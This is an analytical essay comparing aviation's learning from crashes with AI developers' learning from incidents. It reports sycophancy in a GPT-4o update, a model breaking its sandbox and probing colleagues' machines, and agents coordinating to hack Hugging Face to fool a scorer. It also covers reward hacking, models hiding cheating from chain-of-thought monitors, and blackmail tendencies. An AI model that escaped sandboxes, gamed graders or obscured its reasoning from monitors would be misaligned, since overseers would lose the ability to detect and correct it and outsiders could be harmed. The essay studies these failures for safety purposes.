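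Some rough arithmetic helps explain the decision. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, the FAA's estimate of 15.4 crashes works out to one per 9,400 aircraft-years of service. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft flew during the 14 weeks between the December analysis and the second crash, which adds up to about 100 aircraft-years. The estimate therefore implied about a 1% chance of a crash in that time. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reports that the agency told Congress it had used the analysis to validate its directive.

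But the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS misfired. If the true figure was one in ten, the chance of a crash during those 14 weeks was about 10%. Boeing had evidence that the assumption was optimistic. FAA guidance expected pilots to react to this kind of failure within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds, a delay that could have destroyed a real aircraft. The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about this result. An independent review later criticised the FAA's risk method for using subjective judgment in place of data, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 Max risk assessment*.

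The FAA's diagnosis was incomplete too. FAA head Stephen Dickson testified in 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause when it made the estimate. In later written answers, he said it did know after the Lion Air crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. Yet as late as February 2019, FAA officials were blaming the Lion Air pilots and described the crash to the committee's leaders as a one-off. If the cause had been pilot error, it would have been an execution error, and a reminder would have been a reasonable remedy. Because the design was flawed, any crew might face the same emergency, which justified grounding the fleet until Boeing had fixed the software.

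The FAA had started to learn from the first crash, but another aircraft crashed before the correction was ready. A regulator that can't correct a problem quickly can still prevent another crash by grounding the fleet, as the FAA had done with the 787. The FAA instead kept the MAX flying, based on an estimate that depended on a guess about pilots.

The committee also noted that the NTSB's investigation of the 787 had found inadequate testing, lax FAA oversight of Boeing and flawed technical assumptions. The 787's batteries were fixed, but the same faults recurred in the certification of Boeing's next model, the MAX, which the FAA approved more than two years after the NTSB published its findings.

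### Which near misses airlines learn from

Georgetown University describes a near miss as an outcome that would have been worse without good luck. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether US airlines became safer after having near misses. The study used a type of regression suited to counts of rare events. It compares each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines, such as network size, don't distort the result.

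Airlines improved after accidents, both their own and other airlines', and after near misses with obvious signs of danger. They did not improve after near misses that looked harmless.

Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines paid attention to near misses such as fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before. They paid little attention when a plane rolled on the runway when it should have been stationary, which had not yet caused one. An airline can easily mistake such an event for a success because the passengers arrived safely. Madsen still thought airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world.

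The study can't show exactly why airlines improved. Regulators, insurers and passengers all put pressure on an airline after an accident, which may explain some of the improvement. Airlines also tend to do better after an unusually bad period, whether or not anyone learns from it. These problems matter less when comparing the two types of near miss, since neither produced a disaster and yet only the obviously dangerous ones led to improvement. The data stop in 2007, before ASIAS grew to its present size.

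The collision over the Potomac suggests that the weakness remained. The NTSB concluded that controllers and pilots around Reagan National had gradually come to treat visual separation as the normal way to keep helicopters and airplanes apart. Every close encounter that ended safely made the practice look more reliable. To counter this, the researchers advised airlines to reexamine events that the industry once considered unacceptable but have become common.

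Airlines are good at spotting the precursors of accidents that have already happened. But a new type of disaster has no earlier accident to make its precursors look dangerous, so the people who see them are likely to treat them as harmless. Of the results in aviation's record, this one casts the most doubt on the premise that someone notices early errors.

### The conditions that made learning work

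Aviation's success rests on at least seven conditions, each of which supports particular steps of the loop:

- Many similar flights help errors to surface and people to notice them. A hazard that arises once in 10,000 flights would have appeared about 94 times at Reagan National during the 39 months that the NTSB examined, which is often enough to reveal a pattern.
- Limited loss per crash keeps the whole loop running. The two MAX crashes killed 346 people, but the investigators, the regulator and nearly all the world's airliners were still there afterwards, so people could correct the design and apply the lesson elsewhere.
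- Readable evidence serves noticing and diagnosis. Recorders let investigators trace a blocked instruction to a 0.8-second press of a switch. At Reagan National, by contrast, the lack of alarms at low altitude helped hide the problem.
- Independent investigators serve diagnosis, and their published recommendations put pressure on others to make corrections. In early 2019, when the FAA reviewed how Boeing had won approval for MCAS, it found no breach of the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations themselves needed reform.
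- Protected reporting serves noticing, because the person who made a mistake is often the only one who knows about it. Protection alone doesn't produce reports, though. The Army encouraged its personnel to report near misses, but the brigade's safety manager testified that its pilots had filed no hazard reports at all in the year before the collision.
- Slow design change serves the final step, carrying the correction over to the next system. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was only the fourth generation, whereas AI companies replace their leading models within months. Even so, one new piece of software was enough to put MAX pilots in a situation that their experience with earlier 737s had not prepared them for.
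- Authority to stop serves correction, by preventing further harm while engineers work on a fix. It has to rest with someone willing to use it before the evidence is complete. The FAA had the power to ground the MAX in December 2018, when its own staff were already predicting more crashes.

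## Do errors appear first where little is at stake?

Aviation could learn from its crashes because even the worst of them didn't end the industry. The optimists' first premise is that AI mistakes will be at least as recoverable, because they will appear while the most harm they can do is small. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of three incidents that test this premise. An update made ChatGPT flatter its users, a long-running model got around its restrictions while employees were using it, and agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

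### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them into impulsive actions and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI calls this tendency sycophancy.

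OpenAI scores each answer on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and weights each one. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

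Invented numbers show how this can happen without any single change looking harmful. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while signals that track users' approval score them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval carries 15% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.755 to 0.56. At 30% it still does, at 0.71 to 0.62. At 45% the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.665, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. If a team makes three changes that each shift 15% of the weight to approval, it will find nothing wrong by testing each change alone. OpenAI does test many adjustments separately before combining them, and its early assessment was that each of these had looked beneficial on its own.

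The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review. It generally did well on standard evaluations and in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch thought it "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned users who set out to do harm. Staff weighed the testers' concerns against the favourable results and decided to launch the model.

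The error came from training the model to win users' approval, so the A/B test, which measured whether users approved, was poorly suited to catching it. The error did appear at a small scale first, as the premise predicts, but it looked like an improvement.

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. Staff watched how people used it over the weekend and by Sunday, April 27, could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty version for four or five days.

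The company then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to try some updates with volunteer users first, and to announce even subtle updates, since it had thought this one too minor to mention in advance.

Whether this was an execution error depends on how one describes the method. OpenAI still defends using feedback from users, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If that is right, its staff applied a sound method badly, by giving approval too much weight and then overruling the people who sensed a problem. A harsher view is that approval is a poor measure of a good answer however little weight it gets, and that OpenAI had been relying on another signal to hide this fault.

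### Were the stakes low for vulnerable users?

OpenAI could recover from the error by restoring the old model in a day, but it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. So the stakes had risen because people's habits changed, even without any gain in the model's abilities.

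Scale makes this worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Suppose one user in 100,000 was in a state where a flattering answer could contribute to serious harm. An A/B test on 10,000 people would have had about a 10% chance of including even one such user, while a release to all 500 million would have reached 5,000. The rate and test size are assumptions, but the small, safe test is the stage least likely to reveal any rare harm that depends on who is using the model.

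Nobody has shown how many people the April update hurt, if any. Lawsuits over other conversations give some idea of what can go wrong. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) describes a suit by the parents of a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy. They allege that GPT-4o advised her to reduce and then stop her medication, and discouraged her from discussing this with her doctors. She died in February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback, so the withdrawn version is unlikely to be responsible. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. Other families have sued over suicides and killings. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's denial in one case, in which the company blamed a teenager's misuse of the product.

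The plaintiffs have to prove these claims. But if even a few are true, the stakes were high for some users of the version that OpenAI restored, as well as the one it withdrew. OpenAI said the update made GPT-4o "noticeably more" sycophantic, which implies that the tendency was there before. OpenAI could spot a sudden jump in flattery within days, but a milder, steady level would be much harder to see, and users would be exposed to it for far longer.

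Optimists can fairly reply that their argument requires only that errors surface before they can do lasting damage on a large scale, not that nobody gets hurt. By that standard, the GPT-4o case is a success. But this is a weaker claim than OpenAI's phrase "low stakes" suggests, since the error reached much of the world in two days and its worst plausible result included a death.

### The long-running model

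OpenAI's long-running model is a much better example of errors appearing first where little is at stake. Only a limited number of employees were using it when the company noticed the trouble, and the company then paused access and built new safeguards. No success of iterative deployment in the public record so far is better documented.

OpenAI attributes the problem to persistence. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying. In one evaluation, staff had it work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published its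 result. Earlier models in the same position had given up on publishing.

The hole in the sandbox may have been an ordinary execution error, but the evaluations assumed shorter tasks, so they could have missed the behaviour even if staff had run them perfectly. The case is more encouraging than the premise requires, because limited use exposed a flaw in the method as well as mistakes in applying it.

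The harm was small and fell mostly on OpenAI, but the company could not reverse it. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other entrants had already seen the technique. Six successive record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic that another company was testing on the contest. The leak revealed a clever way to train a small model, but publishing something OpenAI badly needed to keep secret would have been just as permanent.

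OpenAI described some actions that its new safeguards missed in the replay and that staff judged minor. In one, without a good reason, the model looked through other machines and tried to enter some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out and did nothing.

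All of this is OpenAI's own account, and no outside investigator checked which episodes it chose to replay or how it graded them. The company also said it was tuning the safeguards to interrupt users less often, which could weaken them, though it aims to avoid that. It reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored access. It published that statement on July 20, 2026, the same day its security staff found evidence that agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face.

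### The break-in at Hugging Face

Before releasing a model, OpenAI measures how well it can attack computer systems, to learn what safeguards it will need. One test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI runs the test without the safeguards in customers' versions. A sandbox is supposed to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other.

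In its technical report, OpenAI traces the behaviour to training in May. On May 8, an agent working on a spreadsheet needed files from the internet, which its sandbox blocked, so it tried and failed to get them through an internal service that supplies software packages. Four days later, another agent used the service to leave a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around then.

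In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and on-call staff traced it to the test but advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. Security staff then discovered the intrusion, took the service offline, closed the gaps they found and allowed testing to resume on July 7. The next day agents got out again by a different route and set up a new message board.

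OpenAI invited outsiders to study what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked at OpenAI for six days on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the new board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but the released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

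Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they did not need to steal answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how flags were obtained, so the agents would have passed without breaking into anything.

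Wijk and colleagues based this on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, which is much better evidence than developers usually share. But OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, and the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. The investigators did not examine the earlier training incidents or the studied agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

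Hugging Face bore most of the harm. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, when the company did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. By then it had rebuilt the affected machines, reported the attack to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens. It had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an open model on its own computers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently related to hacking tests. The agents also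 misused accounts or applications belonging to customers of two other companies.

About a week after the break-in, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An alert on July 19 led staff to the agents, which were by then attacking OpenAI's own research systems. On July 20, staff found credentials that connected the agents to Hugging Face. The company stopped the test and later shut down the research model.

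Some of OpenAI's mistakes closely fit the definition of an execution error, because the company had tools that would have helped and did not use them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it already had monitors that read models' chains of thought during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software around customers' versions can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI produced both results after studying this incident, so they probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked.

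The tasks and the training also contributed to the failure. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and training had sometimes rewarded this persistence. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in this way increasingly often during one of the training runs that shaped the research model. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

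On a narrow reading, the first premise held even here. The behaviour first appeared on May 8, over a spreadsheet, and harmed nobody. But nine weeks later agents were inside another company's servers, and OpenAI had not released the main model in between. Meanwhile, training was reinforcing the behaviour. An early error can grow more dangerous within a single generation of models if the grader rewards it during training.

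### Low stakes by design and low stakes by luck

The harm in all three cases was fairly small compared with what pessimists fear. Developers may have limited in advance how much damage any error could do, or they may have been lucky that a potentially very damaging error did little harm. We can tell which by asking whether the harm would still have been small if something outside the developer's control had been different.

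The command that would have shut down every program within the long-running model's reach did nothing only because, by luck, it timed out. If it had run, it would have affected only programs that the model had permission to stop on one machine, and that limit was deliberate. The public contest entry is a worse case. Once the model was through the sandbox, the harm was small only because of what it happened to be working on.

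It was mostly luck that the Hugging Face breach did not do more harm. Developers around the world download models from the site, but the company found no sign that the agents had tampered with any public model. OpenAI had nothing in place to prevent tampering once its sandbox failed. The agents mostly looked for information about a scorer. Many of their runs ended early on July 12, and the investigators do not know why. Forlini notes that another breach of this kind could hit a bank or a hospital.

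OpenAI's training deserves some credit. Some agents read the message board, judged the attack unethical and left. Once, when an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would be going too far. But the restraint was unreliable. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused, then carried on when another agent posted a go-ahead with a deadline, though nobody with authority had given permission. Because another agent could talk a model out of its restraint, that restraint is a weak basis for calling the stakes low.

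The break-in also shows that stakes don't always rise steadily from research to internal use to public release. For testing, OpenAI gave the research model fewer safeguards than a public one, which was reasonable because a test with the safeguards on would have underestimated what the model could do. But this means a developer has to study a model's most dangerous abilities while little besides the sandbox contains the model. If the sandbox fails, an error in testing can do more harm than the same error in a product.

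The more often a developer loses control of its agents, the less it can rely on luck to prevent serious harm. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, and IBTimes UK reports his allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, of which it had made 27 public. No court has tested the claim, and an agent can escape without attacking anyone. But suppose there were 80 escapes, each with an independent 2% chance of seriously harming outsiders. The chance of at least one such harm would be about 80%. If limits set in advance cut the risk per escape to 0.1%, that chance would fall to about 8%.

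## Are the errors noticed?

The break-in at Hugging Face left a trail that investigators could follow. A mistake in training may leave no trail, yet the optimists' second premise requires someone to notice it. The premise is weakest when a mistake damages the tool that developers use to notice other mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI both made this kind of mistake by accidentally letting graders read the chain of thought of models in training. Each had already released some of those models when it disclosed the error.

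### Why graders should not read the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a high score makes the model more likely to repeat everything it wrote, including its reasoning. If the grader sees only the finished work, the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good, so it writes whatever helps it finish. Because it learned to write from human text, its reasoning usually resembles a person thinking aloud, and a model that is about to cheat often writes that it will. A monitor that reads the reasoning can flag the cheating.

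Now suppose the grader also reads the reasoning and gives zero to any attempt that admits to cheating. In an invented example, a model attempts a hard task 1,000 times. It solves the task honestly 20 times, cheats and says so in its reasoning 300 times, and cheats without mentioning it 30 times. A grader that sees only the results rewards all 350 of these attempts, but a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch most of the cheats. A grader that also reads the reasoning rewards only 50 attempts, 30 of which are silent cheats. Training then makes silent cheating more common, even if the model never plans to deceive, because it reinforces whatever scores well.

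*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes a test of a monitor on OpenAI's most advanced model while it trained on coding tasks. The model had learned to pass tests without doing the work, either by ending the program before all the tests had run or by making the testing software skip them. Both tricks spread to nearly every training environment before staff patched the holes. The monitor, a weaker model called GPT-4o, caught 95% of these cheats when it could read the model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only actions and outputs.

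The researchers then trained a less advanced model on tasks designed to tempt it to cheat. The model could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade it, and an attempt counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests and failed the originals. Under ordinary training the model cheated more and more, and by the middle of training its reasoning nearly always revealed the cheating. In another run, the model was rewarded only if it passed the tests and the monitor didn't flag it. That model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but it still cheated fairly often, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical case, it wrote about which functions to look at and what to double-check, then rewrote a test so that the test would pass.

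The monitor in this experiment read only the reasoning, so one that also looked at the edits would probably have caught such crude cheating. The pressure was also heavy, since the monitor affected every reward. Light pressure only helped. Early in training, the model improved and cheated no more than the ordinary one. Roughly a quarter of the way through, more cheats began to get past the monitor. The harm from exposing a model's reasoning to training pressure therefore depends on the amount of pressure, and nobody knows where the threshold lies for a frontier model. Baker and colleagues could see the change only because they had planted a cheat they could count. On real tasks, a developer would have seen fewer alarms and concluded that the model was behaving better.

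### How Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, reconstructed Anthropic's record in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to training, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so. This was not an execution error, since Anthropic had no settled method to misapply. The policy was explicit by December 2025. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its published report on the model's tests, to clarify that it had continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought.

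Anthropic reported in Claude Opus 4.6's system card that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of its training samples, mostly near the end of training. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that the code that assigned rewards could see the model's reasoning in about 8% of its RL episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had therefore found a small error in Opus 4.6 but missed another, hundreds of times larger, in the same model.

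Commenters on Redwood's post found the fault in two later releases. It affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and a much smaller share for Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026.

The exposure was confined to three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. One commenter argued that it was harmless there, because a grader that checks whether a spreadsheet is right has no reason to take the model's reasoning into account. Others replied that graders often apply general rules of conduct as well, and would mark down reasoning that mentions taking a shortcut. Anthropic's account supports the reply, since in some cases the exposed reasoning went to preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them. Anthropic accepts that this put some supervision on the reasoning. It doesn't know how much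 difference that made, but thinks the fault may plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason without showing it, or to keep secrets.

Exposure dropped between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which allows a rough check. A commenter on the same post, citing the Opus 4.8 system card, reports that the drop had no significant effect on how often the model could complete a hidden task undetected, or on how well a reader could follow its steps. This is mildly reassuring, but the two models differ in other ways, and a model trained partly on its predecessors' text could inherit their habits after the original fault is gone.

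Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Redwood post, guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that the accidents are not the main cause. He suspects that Anthropic's models don't separate their private reasoning clearly from their answers, so training that polishes the answers also polishes the reasoning. If he is right, preventing every accident would leave most of the problem in place.

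### How hard the fault was to find

Redwood estimates that noticing the 8% fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours. It suggests having someone read 100 randomly chosen inputs to the graders. On average, about eight would have contained reasoning that should not have been there, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 4,000. Reading 100 inputs would have had at most a 1% chance of exposing the smaller leak, and a 95% chance would have required reading about 30,000.

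Redwood thinks Anthropic could have spent a couple of person-weeks building a process that caught most faulty environments before it trained on them. One test would alter only the reasoning in a stored episode and rerun the grader. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader has access to reasoning it shouldn't.

These are outsiders' estimates, and Redwood describes its account of what went wrong as wild speculation. It guesses that many teams were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. The person reading the 100 samples might also have missed the problem if they didn't know that graders must not see the reasoning. And any check looks easy in hindsight. But Anthropic didn't need much foresight, since it had already dealt with exposed reasoning in Opus 4 and again in Opus 4.6.

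The fault could not be seen in the models' behaviour, though it was plain in the training records. Aviation had a similar case at Reagan National, where a radar database showed helicopters repeatedly passing close to airplanes, but the FAA had not used it to look for such encounters. Learning from an error like this requires someone to look for it and to know what to look for.

Redwood doesn't think the episode is typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company's case for Mythos Preview relied little on reading the model's reasoning, and Anthropic presumably takes more care with what it does rely on. Redwood worries more that slips like this will become more common as companies hand more of the development work to AI systems, which currently try hardest on work that someone might check. It warns that the period in which such failures are "mostly embarrassing rather than catastrophic"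 is ending.

### What OpenAI found when it scanned its records

The same Redwood post praised OpenAI for seemingly having kept its models' reasoning out of training. But OpenAI had made the same mistake.

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when graders can read a model's chain of thought and ran it over past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. It found that graders had been able to do so in some of the training for several recent models. One was GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI had named that model as the first for which it would publish a new safety measurement. In the same post, it restated its commitment not to put training pressure directly on its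 frontier models' reasoning.

OpenAI investigated whether the exposure had done any damage. It found no clear difference between the scores of graders that could read the reasoning and graders that couldn't. Its measure of monitorability stayed fairly steady through the affected stages of training. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and got the same monitorability score, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning, nearly all on more samples than the accident had affected in any released model. The properties it tracked in these experiments did not change substantially.

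OpenAI showed Redwood an early draft, and after Redwood complained that crucial information was missing, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood concluded that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. It also judged that the published evidence would not be convincing at all if it assumed OpenAI was selecting what to report. Several of OpenAI's reassurances depend on data it has not shared.

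### Why small effects escape the tests

The remaining 20% comes from the gap between what the tests can detect and what training can respond to. Two graders with slightly different instructions will disagree on some attempts even if neither can see the reasoning. Redwood supposes they might disagree 3% of the time. If access to the reasoning changed another 1% of scores, the comparison could easily miss the change because it would be smaller than the ordinary disagreement. Training may still respond to it, because ordinary disagreements push the model in different directions and largely cancel out, while a small penalty on one kind of statement pushes it consistently in one direction.

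The scale of training makes a small effect matter more. Redwood guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking may have produced ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, during this phase. If the faulty grader handled 1.5% of them and reading the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, 1.5 billion tokens would be affected. Redwood thinks that could exceed the amount in almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the real figure but treats it as a commercial secret.

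Redwood also describes how the monitorability score could fail to detect the damage. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts the faulty grader saw, and the grader penalised only those attempts. That would be about 15 attempts per million across all of training (Redwood's post gives ten times as many, apparently because of an arithmetic error). Over time the model could learn to stop mentioning the wish. The rest of its reasoning would read as before, so a score based on other kinds of behaviour would not change. Redwood puts the chance that training suppressed something of this sort at perhaps 3%.

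Even then, Redwood expects the chain of thought would usually still expose a harmful action, because the model would need to reason about how to carry it out. But the developer would lose the early warning that the model had a bad aim. OpenAI's staff told Redwood they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may well have read enough transcripts to notice a model that wrote about seeking power in one of every thousand attempts.

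Redwood cautions against treating accidental grading as the main threat. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, which could pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor. Training on final answers can also change how a model reasons. Either effect might matter more than the accident, and OpenAI's scanner, which can find a misconfigured grader, can't detect them.

### Iterating until the problem disappears from view

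The accidents put unintended pressure on reasoning. John Wentworth, the alignment researcher whose list of obstacles to trial and error appears earlier, thinks ordinary safety training produces similar pressure by design. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop their programs from reporting errors. The dashboard improves while customers see the same failures, and later failures go unnoticed.

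Wentworth argues that training on human feedback removes the problems people can see and favours the ones they systematically overlook, because people reward what looks good to them. This doesn't depend on the model being clever or deceptive. He thinks one of the most likely ways for AI development to go wrong is that a company sees a problem in advance, trains the model until the problem is no longer visible, and never finds the cause.

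An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead a careful developer. Suppose a model has 100 bad habits, of which tests can detect 90. Each round of training removes nine in ten of the detectable habits and one in ten of the others. After two rounds, 0.9 detectable habits and 8.1 undetectable ones remain on average. The total has fallen about elevenfold, but the test results show a hundredfold improvement, and nine in ten of the remaining habits are undetectable. A developer that used its test record to estimate c, the share of errors it corrects, would get 0.9, but the figure for most of the remaining habits is 0.1.

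In this example, training only fails to remove hidden problems. Training did worse in an experiment by Baker and colleagues, where it turned visible cheating into hidden cheating.

Companies and governments have always rewarded people for hiding problems, and humanity has survived, which is an obvious objection to Wentworth's argument. He accepts the premise but replies that such organisations often learn of their hidden problems only after a disaster, and that humanity survived because 20th-century technology made it hard to kill everyone. His argument is therefore compatible with a long run of recoverable failures. Aviation has had such a run, and it improved because crashes are hard to hide and investigators can work backwards from the wreckage. Hidden errors in AI may also surface as harm, as they did at Hugging Face. If Wentworth is right about the mechanism, the outcome depends on how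 bad the first visible harm is.

Some harms also develop too slowly to cause an obvious accident. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, but over decades it also made people less intelligent and more aggressive, which no laboratory test of an engine would have revealed.

A developer can limit the selection he describes by keeping some of its tests out of training. In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic says it never trains against some of its monitors and audits. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a separate, simple test that reproduces it, and write training data that resembles neither. For subtler problems, they act only once they are confident they understand the cause. Fixing one of these, in which models resorted to blackmail, took several months. Anthropic has deliberately left another unfixed, a tendency to leak evidence of wrongdoing,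 because it has not yet studied the cause enough.

This addresses the concern about the executive's dashboard, and Anthropic's willingness to leave a visible problem alone is good evidence that it takes the point seriously. But it depends on how well staff carry it out, and the 8% fault was a breach of this kind of separation. Staff also still decide what to fix based on what the monitors catch. Baker and colleagues noticed the same thing in their own work. OpenAI patched the loopholes its monitor flagged and left the others, which could slowly favour cheats that the monitor misses, though they had seen no sign of this.

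When Anthropic tested its training monitor on a set of realistic cheats, the monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. The cheats it missed included doing only the part of a task that the grader would check, and stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Such cheats look like ordinary work, so one would expect them to survive Wentworth's kind of selection. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite cheats that the monitor had caught. With one attempt at each, the model made them harder to detect, but all of them still raised a serious alarm. With up to 50 attempts and a view of the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of them below the threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because the company doesn't train against the monitor, but the result is still a fair indication of how quickly the monitor could fail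 if someone did so by accident.

### How much the reasoning still shows

In late 2025, the evidence on monitorability was fairly encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations to test whether a monitor could tell from a model's reasoning what the model had done and why. One type planted a hint in the question and checked whether the monitor could tell that the hint had changed the answer. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and in almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions. Models that thought for longer were easier to monitor. Monitorability didn't fall much over two large reinforcement learning runs, and it rose at the start.

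OpenAI warned that two runs are limited evidence and that much larger ones might behave differently. Larger models could also do more of their thinking internally, without writing it down. A smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. OpenAI calls the extra cost a monitorability tax, and a developer in a race may not want to pay it. Monitors also did very badly on one of the suite's tasks, which was meant to show whether a model's reasoning reveals sycophancy, the same fault that OpenAI's review of GPT-4o missed in April 2025.

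OpenAI also tested whether models can disguise their reasoning. Researchers gave 13 models instructions about how to think, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often noted in their reasoning that they were failing. Telling a model that it was being monitored raised compliance only slightly. Larger models complied somewhat more often, but longer thinking and more RL reduced compliance.

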